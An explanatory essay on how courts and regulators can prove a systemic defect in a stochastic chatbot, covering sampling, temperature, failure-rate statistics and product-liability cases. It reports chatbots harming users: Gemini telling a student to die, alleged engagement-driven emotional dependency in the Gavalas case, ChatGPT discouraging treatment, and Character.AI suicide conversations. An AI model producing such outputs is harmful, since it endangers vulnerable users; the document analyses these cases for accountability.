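# Proving a systemic defect in a stochastic AI system from sampled outputs

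## Background: random outputs, failure rates and standards of proof

Chatbots and other generative AI systems are stochastic, meaning that their output is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. This makes it hard to prove fault when an answer does harm. A court or regulator usually starts from one stored conversation, which does not show how often other users get the same result or whether the system is to blame. A claimant or agency ultimately wants to establish a systemic defect, which is a property of the system itself that makes a harmful output recur at a rate or in a way that the applicable law does not allow.

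In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of aging adults when it replied with a message that included the words "You are a waste of time and resources" and ended by asking the student to die. In the CBS News article *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google called the reply an example of the "non-sensical responses" that large language models sometimes give, and said it had taken action to prevent similar ones. The student's sister, Sumedha Reddy, thought that "something slipped through the cracks" and that the message could have been fatal to a reader already considering self-harm. The two accounts differ on whether the reply was closer to a fluke or a fault. Nobody gave a figure for how often such replies occur, though Reddy, who had never seen anything as malicious, had come across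 people with technical knowledge who said this kind of thing happens all the time.

The same disagreement has since reached the courts. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, who had died by suicide after long conversations with Gemini, sued Google. "This was not a malfunction," he argues in the complaint, as quoted in *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026). He alleges that Google designed Gemini never to break character and to maximize engagement through emotional dependency. Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but that "AI models are not perfect", and that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times.

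### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text as input. A different choice early on therefore changes the probabilities for every later token.

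Temperature controls how strongly the weighting favors the most likely token. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. For three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The third token's probability falls below 2% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 19% at 2. If that token starts a harmful reply, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes a tenfold difference to how often users see the reply.

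Output can vary even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the likeliest token and should in theory produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on traffic, affects the order of the additions. The company gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. After the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic,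 all 1,000 texts were the same, but the software ran more slowly (in a timing test on a smaller model, 42 seconds instead of 26). Whoever runs the servers can therefore make outputs exactly reproducible at some loss of speed, while an outside investigator has to test the service as the operator runs it.

The amount of variation left at temperature zero depends on the model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and in about 9% with the open model llama3.1-8b. Altering the prompts raised those figures to 57% and 27%, and at a temperature of 0.7 almost every run produced a new text. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), warns that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic". *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models do not accept the setting.

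The best evidence of what the public received comes from testing at the temperature the public had. Testing at temperature zero, where it is available, produces evidence that looks tidier, but it changes what is measured. Suppose a harmful reply depends on one token, to which the model gives a probability of 10%. Users at a temperature of 1 will see the reply about one time in ten, and a tester at zero will almost never see it. If the token's probability were 60%, the tester would see the reply nearly every time. *GYROval* reports a worked true-or-false example by Miller in which moving from a temperature of 1 to zero shifts the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

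### Three answers in *Matter of Weber*

A New York court encountered this variability in *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a dispute over a family trust. Charles Ranson, the beneficiary's expert witness, had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check a damages calculation, but could not recall his prompt when he testified. The judge asked Copilot on a court computer what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. It answered $949,070.97, which did not match the expert's figure. The same prompt on two other court computers gave $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

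The three figures differ by at most about 0.3%. Judge Schopf conceded that the variations were not large, but held that "the fact there are variations at all" called into question Copilot's reliability for producing evidence. The judge had other reasons for distrust, mainly that nobody had explained to the court how Copilot worked. The ruling was that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that courts should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it.

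This seems right as a ruling on an expert who could not reconstruct his own method, but it goes a little too fast as reasoning about stochastic systems. Variation is not the same as error, because three identical answers could all be wrong and three slightly different ones could all be close enough for the purpose. The opinion gives no independently calculated value to compare the three answers with, so the test showed that Copilot's output varied but not how far it was from the correct value. The test also used only three draws, a draw being one output generated from one prompt. Three draws are enough to show that answers differ but far too few to show how widely they range.

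### Chance and defect

A system can produce random outputs and still be defective. Chance determines which output a user gets on a given occasion, but the probabilities result from the developer's work, including the training data, the training itself, the standing instructions, the filters and the temperature. A failure can be unpredictable each time and still recur at a steady rate, and with enough use even a very low rate will regularly produce failures. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, ten million conversations will contain about a hundred such cases.

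*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5, whose temperature users cannot set, wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The individual test cases could differ across three runs, but the success rate stayed close to 96% each time. Three runs of one task are weak evidence for a general rule, though probability theory predicts this pattern when the model, its settings and the prompts all stay the same.

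The gap between a single output and the rate matters more with harmful requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put such requests to models repeatedly and recorded whether each output was a refusal. The result flipped between runs at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Judging each prompt by a single run misclassified 7.6% of the prompts. A complainant's screenshot therefore does not prove a pattern, nor does a developer refute the complaint by trying the prompt once and getting a refusal.

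A developer could perhaps sometimes blame a harmful answer on rounding errors in the servers, but the measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) limit that excuse. Across several kinds of processor, hardware-level variation had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1. Rounding errors can therefore change the outcome when the model was already close to choosing another token, but they are a poor explanation for a token it had given almost no probability. They may still contribute indirectly, because a harmless-looking change early in an answer can lead to harmful text many sentences later.

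A failure that recurs at a steady rate is not necessarily a defect, because the rate may be so low, or the harm so slight, that the law tolerates it.

### Four questions

Parties to a dispute over a harmful output often argue four questions as if they were one: whether the failure recurs, how often and under what conditions it does, whether that rate is legally unacceptable, and whether the failure caused this particular injury.

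The Michigan conversation proves only that Gemini could produce such a reply. To show that the reply recurs, someone would have to run the same conversation many times on the same version of the system. Outsiders may no longer be able to do this, because Google said it had acted to prevent similar outputs, and a system changed after the event is a different system for this purpose.

The failure rate is the share of outputs that are harmful, and it is meaningful only for a stated system version and a stated set of prompts. Google's phrase "generally perform well" is a claim about a failure rate that specifies neither. In the Gavalas case, Angelo reports, the company also pointed to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass all the critical tests on self-harm. Google released Gemini 3 the month after Gavalas died on October 2, 2025, so that evaluation tested a version he never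 used.

Legal tests of defect, not sampling, determine whether a failure rate is unacceptable. A rate of one in a thousand might be excellent for restaurant tips but intolerable for drug doses.

Proving what caused one person's injury is also separate from proving a failure rate. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) describes a suit by Scott Winters, who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Even if Winters could prove that ChatGPT gives bad advice on such symptoms in a known share of conversations, he would still have to show that his own conversation contained bad advice, that he relied on it, and that earlier treatment would have spared him harm. He might prove all three from his own records without knowing the failure rate.

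### Statistical terms

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (4th ed., 2025), from the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, is a standard guide to statistics for American judges. A population is the full set of outputs, people or claims that an investigator wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every answer a chatbot gave to questions about chest pain in one month. A sample is the part of the population that the investigator examines. A sample is representative if it was chosen in a way that makes its failure rate an estimate of the population's failure rate without systematic error. A folder of complaints, for example, is hardly a representative sample.

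Suppose an investigator draws 400 answers at random from that month and finds 12 harmful. The estimated failure rate is 3%, but another 400 would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. It is a range computed from the sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Here the 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies in this particular range, though lawyers often read it that way. Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* notes that the manual's statistics chapter, by Kaye and Stern, names several frequently cited court decisions that got the definition wrong.

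A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if some hypothesis were true, for example that the true failure rate is an acceptable 1%. At that rate, 400 answers would include 4 harmful ones on average, and the probability of 12 or more is roughly 0.001. If 12 are observed, either something very unusual happened or the rate is above 1%.

Tests can err in both directions. A false positive is a finding that the system exceeds the acceptable rate when it does not, and a false negative is a failure to find an excess that exists. Power is the probability that a test detects a failure rate of a given size when it exists. Say that the investigator decides in advance to report an excess if at least 9 of the 400 answers are harmful. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time will then trigger a false positive in about 2% of such tests. For a system with a true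 rate of 3% the power is about 85%. For one with a true rate of 2%, twice what is acceptable, it is only about 40%, and the system will pass more often than not. A clean result from a test with low power is weak evidence of safety. (The words false positive and false negative also apply to a label, the decision that a single output is or is not harmful, which can itself be wrong.)

### Standards of proof

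In a civil case, the claimant must usually prove that the alleged facts are more likely than not to be true. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or preponderance of the evidence in American courts. A regulator's standard depends on its statute. A US agency that has to prove a violation at a formal hearing must usually meet the civil standard, but it can often open an investigation or demand records with much less evidence. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

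These standards are easily confused with the percentages in a statistical report. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there are no excess failures, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the claim of excess failures is 95% likely to be true. That likelihood also depends on the other evidence. Similarly, "more likely than not" describes how sure the court must be of the failure rate, and does not require the system to fail more than half the time. A claimant can prove on the balance of probabilities that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations.

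## What the law requires before a repeated failure counts as a defect

A claimant who proves that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations still has to persuade the court that this is a defect. The rules for deciding that come mostly from cases about physical products, such as cars and medical implants, and courts have only begun to apply them to chatbots.

### Defects in manufacture, design and warnings

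In most American states, the seller of a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands, and the seller is liable for it even if it took all possible care. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The test for a warning defect is similar, with a reasonable warning or instruction in place of the alternative design.

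Courts judge designs by two main tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's danger against its benefits and the cost of a safer design. States differ in which they use. Florida's Supreme Court, in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), kept the consumer-expectation test and rejected the Restatement's requirement that every claimant prove a safer design was available.

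A harmful output resembles a manufacturing defect in being a rare bad item in a long series of good ones, but it doesn't depart from the product's design. A cracked bottle left the factory different from the rest, whereas a chatbot company gives every user of a version the same model, and the harmful answer comes from the same probabilities as the harmless ones. A claimant could reply that the intended design includes the behavior the developer promised, for example in a published policy that the chatbot will never encourage suicide. This argument has some force, but it would turn every breach of a developer's policy into a manufacturing defect, however rare or costly to fix, and it would reward developers for promising little. The category fits better where some copies of the system went wrong, for example because an engineer loaded the wrong settings on some of the servers. A higher failure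 rate on those servers than on the others would then be good evidence of a manufacturing defect.

For a model that works as built, design defect is the more natural category. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant needs the actual failure rate, the rate a safer design would have achieved, and some account of that design's drawbacks. A filter that stops nine in ten harmful answers supports the claim strongly if it rarely blocks anything else, but only weakly if it makes the chatbot useless for medical questions. The consumer-expectation test depends less directly on failure rates. Most people probably expect a chatbot to get some opening hours wrong but never to tell them to die. For many failures between these extremes, the technology is too new for users to have settled expectations.

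Chatbot companies commonly tell users that the system can make mistakes, but not which mistakes or how often. This notice is relevant to both consumer expectations and the adequacy of warnings. If a company's own records showed that its chatbot often got drug doses wrong, a claimant could argue that the company should have warned about drug doses in particular. The claimant would need a failure rate for that subject and evidence that the company knew or should have known it. The argument is weaker when the user was a child in crisis, because a better notice might not have protected the child.

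In some circumstances, American law also lets a claimant prove a defect without a failure rate. Under the Restatement, a court may infer a defect from a single incident if incidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and the evidence rules out other causes. The Gemini reply in Michigan might qualify, but the claimant would have to rule out the user's own prompts as the cause, which is easier with a homework question than with a long role-play.

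### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and whether a chatbot is a product is disputed. The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became addicted to Character A.I., an app whose chatbots imitate fictional and real people, and that he died by suicide moments after a last exchange with one of the chatbots. Character Technologies and its co-defendants, including Google, asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech.

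To decide what counts as a product, the court began with earlier cases where judges had refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, rejecting claims such as that a video game or film had inspired a killing. Courts had split over virtual platforms. A California state court found Facebook closer to a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state allowed product claims over the functions of social media apps. A Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, because the plaintiff claimed that the app's design distracted the driver.

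The Florida federal court followed the Lyft approach. Garcia complained about some content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained about design choices: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and had no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. The court held that Character A.I. was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". It added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

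The *Garcia* distinction between content and design is easier to draw for a social network, where users write the posts and the company designs the feed, than for a chatbot, where the company's design generates the words. It still matters for statistical evidence, because a count of harmful outputs alone is a fact about content, and a defendant relying on *Garcia* will say so. If the count falls sharply when the company turns on an age check or turns off the chatbot's human mannerisms, it becomes evidence about a design feature. Claimants therefore have a reason to measure failure rates with and without the feature they object to.

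The court was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was protected speech. The defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media but had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech. Character Technologies immediately asked for permission to appeal, and FIRE, a free-speech organization, filed a brief supporting the request. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory". The case settled in January 2026, so *Garcia* remains a ruling by one trial judge, who had to accept the mother's allegations as true at that stage, and other courts are free to disagree. But it has shown claimants how to plead. The complaint against Google over Jonathan Gavalas' death, filed two months after the settlement, also concentrates on design.

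A claimant who fails to show that an AI system is a product can still sue for negligence, and the *Garcia* court also let that claim proceed. It reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. A negligence claimant uses a failure rate somewhat differently, as evidence of what a careful company would have discovered and done.

### A significant number of failures

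American vehicle-safety law comes closer than these general tests to a rule about failure rates. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, manufacturers must notify owners of safety defects, and since amendments in 1974 they must also repair them for free. The Act's purpose is to prevent accidents, so the government does not need an injured claimant to enforce it. The Act now also governs recalls of automated vehicles. It does not apply to chatbots, but courts applying it have had to decide how many failures make a defect.

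The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually known as *Wheels*. General Motors had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with 810,000 wheels of a type that sometimes broke. The government produced sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 broken wheels. Its statistician projected that the government could have documented 1,503 broken wheels by contacting every owner known to have reported a failure. These counts are about 0.05% and 0.19% of the wheels, and both are minimums because some owners presumably never reported a failure.

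The appeals court held that a vehicle or component is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes foreseeable misuse, but failures from ordinary aging and wear don't count. The court rejected GM's argument that only failures on trucks carrying no more than the specified load should count. It also rejected the trial judge's holding that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever their cause.

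A footnote that later courts have relied on defines a "significant" number of failures as one that is more than trivial. Whether a number is significant depends on the component's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable components, and the component's importance to safety. The court set no minimum. The number does not have to be a substantial percentage of the components made, and normally will not be.

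The court also divided the burden of proof. The government must first show a significant number of failures by a preponderance of the evidence. If the component should last as long as the vehicle, as a wheel should, the court presumes that the failures happened in ordinary use, and the government does not have to explain them. The manufacturer can then try to prove that owners caused the failures by gross abuse that nobody could have foreseen. GM got the chance to prove this because some of the government's own witnesses had badly overloaded their trucks, one of which weighed 9,700 pounds with its load. But GM had attached a plate to each truck giving a maximum of 7,500 pounds, when the true limit for trucks with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. The court suggested that the government might well win at trial, because GM could have foreseen that owners would overload trucks whose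 plates overstated the limit.

The same reasoning could apply to prompts. Users who misstate their age, or who mention suicidal thoughts halfway through a homework session, are using a chatbot foreseeably. Someone who spends a weekend writing a prompt to defeat the safeguards is closer to the owner who loads a truck to twice its limit. A company that advertises its chatbot as a companion or a health adviser makes a wider range of uses foreseeable, much as GM did with its plate.

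### Why thousands of complaints were not enough

Thirteen years later the government lost a case with far more complaints. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), the government alleged that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 "X-cars" locked too early when drivers braked, which sent the cars into a spin. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the Act, said it was prepared to classify more than 4,000 complaints as probable cases. Twelve drivers testified in person and 41 more by deposition. An NHTSA engineer also reviewed 109 written declarations and found about three-quarters of them consistent with rear-wheel lock-up. From this review, a statistician inferred that about 1,400 of the roughly 2,000 complaints then in hand were also consistent with lock-up.

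The appeals court accepted that the drivers had skidded. But a car that skids, unlike a wheel that breaks, may be working as its engineers intended, since any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a slippery road. The government therefore had to prove that these cars skidded when a sound car would not have. The court thought that even experienced drivers could not judge this, because they could not accurately assess the road, the tires and their own braking. Of the reported skids, 82.5% had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

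The government argued in the alternative that an unusually high rate of complaints would suggest that the car was at fault, regardless of what individual drivers could judge. GM replied that publicity explained the rate. In January 1983 NHTSA had given television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw it. GM and NHTSA received more reports in the following two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, there had been only 124 complaints about the 611,651 X-cars that remained in the configuration at issue after two recalls, or about one for every 4,900 cars. That was comparable to the rate for other models that NHTSA had investigated and cleared.

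Physical tests by GM and NHTSA, covering 302 X-cars and 528 cars of other models in total, then settled the matter. The X-cars were no more likely to lock their rear wheels than the others, and no test reproduced the incidents drivers had described or found a mechanical cause. The court said that complaints can sometimes be enough to establish an initial case, and that the government does not have to supply an engineering explanation, though the lack of one can count against it.

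Some harmful outputs resemble broken wheels because the failure is evident from the text. If a chatbot urges a user to commit suicide, for example, a modest number of authenticated cases might suffice under the *Wheels* approach. Other outputs are more like skids. If a chatbot agrees too readily with a user's business plan, or says a symptom is probably harmless and turns out to be wrong, a competent adviser with the same information might have given the same answer. A claimant relying on outputs of this second kind would do well to compare them with answers from other chatbots or human professionals before the defendant does.

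GM also relied on accident statistics, in which X-cars did better than various competitors. NHTSA objected that these figures would conceal a rare brake problem, because driver error causes most accidents. The court called the agency's arguments "substantial" but did not need to rule on them. The objection seems right, and it applies whenever a company answers a complaint about a rare and dangerous kind of output by citing a good overall safety score.

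The trial judge in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 1987) had also ruled against the government because the risk was not unreasonable even if a defect existed. The judge weighed the severity of the harm, its frequency compared with other cars, and the consequences of reducing the risk. Making the rear wheels less likely to lock would have made the front wheels more likely to lock and increased stopping distances. The appeals court expressed no opinion on this reasoning, which is close to the risk-utility test. Chatbots present a similar trade-off, because a stricter filter also refuses more legitimate questions.

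### The safety people are entitled to expect

European product liability law uses a single test instead of the American categories. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which Britain adopted in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A judge decides what people are *entitled* to expect, which may be more or less than what they actually expect.

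In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's top court applied this test to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators that might fail. Courthouse News reported that the original pacemakers were destroyed before anyone tested them, so there was no proof that any particular patient's device was faulty. The German court that referred the case had asked about devices from a group with a "significantly increased risk of failure" (Hunton & Williams, 2015) and about series in which a significant number had malfunctioned. The EU court ruled that when products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that the individual device is faulty. The manufacturer also had to pay for replacing them.

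The court based this on the patients' vulnerability and the devices' "abnormal potential for damage". Lonardo, in a King's College London blog post, points out that the court did not define "abnormal". The barrister West (2015), in *Defective Products*, reads the decision as limited to products for vulnerable users with an abnormally high potential for harm. On that reading, the decision might apply to a chatbot sold for managing insulin doses but is unlikely to apply to one that plans holidays.

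*Boston Scientific* decided whether a patient had to prove that a particular pacemaker was defective, given that pacemakers from one series can differ physically. That question mostly does not arise for AI systems, because two users of the same chatbot version have the same model, so a defect in one user's system is a defect in the other's. The ruling is more useful as authority that an increased risk of failure can itself be a defect, before the failure occurs, if the possible harm is grave enough, though the court gave no figure for the increase.

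### A failure rate twice the benchmark

The UK Supreme Court had to work with actual failure rates in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd* (2022). John Hastings had received a metal-on-metal artificial hip in 2009 and needed a second operation, called a revision, in 2012. No artificial hip lasts for ever, so nobody could be entitled to one that never failed. The parties agreed that this model was defective if it was more than trivially worse than the non-metal-on-metal hips surgeons would otherwise have used. The main measure was the time until revision.

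According to official guidance, the best hips had a revision rate of 10% or less after ten years. In national registry data, this model's rate was 23.2% (95% confidence interval 18.4% to 28.9%). However, the manufacturers' statistician, Robert Platt, gave reasons for doubting the comparison, and Hastings did not challenge his evidence or call a statistician in reply.

Platt first identified two surgeons with unusual results. One had implanted 18 of the hips, 10 of which needed revision, and the other had implanted 77, 25 of which did. Excluding their patients lowered the estimate to 14.3%, with an interval from 9.8% to 20.7%. The official method treated a hip as meeting the benchmark if its interval included 10%, so this hip now narrowly met it.

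Platt's other main objection was confounding, meaning that the difference in rates could be due to the patients rather than the hips. Surgeons had given this model mainly to younger and more active people, most of them men, who tend to wear out any hip sooner. Data on how active they were was missing, so nobody could adjust for it properly. The trial judge also accepted that alarming publicity about metal-on-metal hips had made surgeons quicker to operate again, which raised the revision rate regardless of how the hip performed. Hastings then relied on surgeons' concerns, official safety alerts and the manufacturers' withdrawal of the product. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's conclusion that these did not prove a defect, partly because the alerts had themselves relied on revision rates that were no longer considered reliable.

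The confidence-interval rule is a doubtful guide for a civil court because it favours the product when the data are uncertain. The less data there is, the wider the interval and the easier it is for the product to pass. An estimate of 14.3% with an interval that barely extends down to 10% still suggests that the rate was more likely than not above the benchmark. If sampling error had been the only problem, Hastings would have had a respectable argument on the balance of probabilities. Confounding was the greater obstacle, because more data of the same kind would not have removed it.

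A comparison between chatbots would face the same objections. A companion app popular with lonely teenagers will have more conversations about self-harm than an office assistant, and more harmful replies in total, even if both give the same replies to the same messages. A few very heavy users could account for much of the total, as the two surgeons did. An investigator can avoid part of the problem by comparing the systems on the same prompts.

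### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products. Member states must write the Directive into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Under the Directive's recitals, a substantial modification through a software update counts as a new placing on the market, so for a chatbot that changes every few months, the date of the version may determine which rules apply.

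The Directive now expressly treats software as a product, and its recitals name AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The recitals also exclude information as such, such as the content of an e-book. This resembles the distinction in *Garcia*, and European defendants will no doubt argue that a chatbot's answer is information. The basic test is still whether a product provides the safety that a person is entitled to expect, but the Directive adds the safety that the law requires. The circumstances for the court to consider include foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

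The larger change is in how a claimant can prove a defect. It works in steps:

1. The claimant presents facts and evidence that make the claim plausible. A saved conversation and medical records might be enough, though national courts will have to decide what plausibility requires.

2. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. For a chatbot this could include conversation logs, test results and records of which version was running. Where trade secrets are involved, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains, courts can restrict access to documents or hearings, or allow redactions.

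3. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence. It must do the same in two situations listed in a summary by the European Parliament: if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the harm in question, or if an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use caused the damage.

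4. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

5. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works inside.

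6. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Disclosure is probably the most valuable of these for proving a systemic defect. An outsider usually cannot calculate a failure rate because the company holds the logs, but under the Directive, a court may find the system defective without a failure rate if the company withholds them. The outcome is less clear if the company has already deleted the logs in the ordinary course of business, because they may then no longer be at its disposal.

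The presumption for obvious malfunctions would suit a case where a chatbot tells a student to die, but it is a poor fit for a plausible but wrong drug dose, which only an expert would recognize as a malfunction. Step 5 should help more in countries such as Germany, where a civil court normally has to be fully convinced, than in countries where the ordinary standard is the balance of probabilities. Under that lower standard, showing that a defect is "likely" may be little easier than proving it outright. This text would have better supported Hastings's complaint that the rules of proof made his case excessively difficult. However, Scotland's appeal judges saw no sign that he had struggled to find experts or data, and the UK is no longer bound by EU directives.

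Manufacturers still have a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may limit it. Developers of stochastic systems may find this defense hard to use, because a failure was discoverable if a few thousand test conversations would have revealed it.

### One failure rate under five tests

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year with users in crisis and encourages self-harm in 1 of every 5,000, or 200 a year. Its main rivals fail equally often. An available filter would reduce the 200 to 20, but would also wrongly cut off 10,000 conversations that were helping the user.

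| Test | What the court compares the rate with | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations (US) | What ordinary users expect | Probably a defect, since few users expect this ever to happen |
| Risk-utility (US) | The rate with a safer design, and the cost of that design | Depends on whether avoiding 180 harmful conversations justifies 10,000 interruptions |
| Significant number of failures (US vehicles, by analogy) | No fixed level; comparable components and importance to safety both count | Probably a defect, since 200 grave failures in ordinary use are more than trivial |
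| No worse than the alternatives (the test agreed for the British hip) | The rate of competing products | No defect |
| Entitled expectation (new EU directive) | The safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires | Open; the rivals' equal rate favors the company, and the gravity of the harm favors the claimant |

None of these tests sets an absolute level at which a failure rate becomes a defect. The 10% figure in the hip case came from medical guidance. In several of the tests, the graver the harm, the lower the failure rate a court is likely to accept. Comparing a product only with its rivals is a weak test because an entire industry can be unsafe. Comparing it with a safer design avoids that problem, but the claimant has to show that the design was feasible when the company released the product. Under both the British Act and the new Directive, a product is not defective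 merely because a better one came out later.

The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of test. Courts have counted failures per wheel, per car and per hip, and each owner or patient had only a few. A chatbot user may have hundreds of conversations. If 1 in 5,000 conversations is harmful, someone who has 500 in a crisis year has almost a 10% chance of at least one harmful conversation, assuming the conversations are independent. A company will prefer to quote the rate per conversation, or the even lower rate per message.

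## Statistical theory: what repeated outputs can and cannot show

Whichever legal test applies, the parties have to estimate the failure rate from a limited number of sampled outputs. How much those outputs can prove depends on how many there are, how the investigator chose the prompts and when testing stopped.

### Reproducing a failure

An investigator who responds to a complaint by rerunning the prompt can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose that the prompt gives a harmful output once in 1,000 draws and that the draws are independent, meaning that one result does not change the probabilities of the next. The probability that 100 reruns are all harmless is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the investigator has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure. For any failure rate p and number of draws n, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a 95% chance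 of seeing at least one failure requires n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), which rounds up to 2,995 draws.

If a prompt failed one time in 20, 100 reruns would all be harmless less than 1% of the time. A hundred harmless reruns are therefore strong evidence against a failure rate that high, but they are consistent with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

The same arithmetic applies to a set of different prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses it to assess published safety tests, including AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A system that fails on 1 in 1,000 such requests would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a system that fails on 1 in 100.

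### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate may well be higher. The usual solution is to calculate the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. This upper limit is the rate p at which n harmless draws in a row would have a probability of 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n, known as the rule of three. It is about 3% after 100 harmless draws and about 0.1% after 3,000.

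*Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025) gives American judges an example from firearms evidence. Examiners compared 45 pairs of cartridge cases fired from different guns and made no mistakes, but the 95% interval for their error rate runs from 0 to 6.5%.

Two systems that produce no failures in a sample may still have very different failure rates, because such a result sets only an upper limit on each rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which 2,000 draws per model typically contained no failure. The results could not show whether further training had made failures rarer, which a claimant proposing a safer design would need to know.

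A test with no failures can still be stronger evidence than a test with one. Suppose the dispute is whether a system fails on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. At 1%, a test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures. By Kaur's formula, a result of no failures is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one. Even exactly one failure favors the lower rate, by a factor of about 7. If the disputed rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, neither result would do much to persuade a court, because no failures favors the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3 and one failure favors the higher rate by about 1.5.

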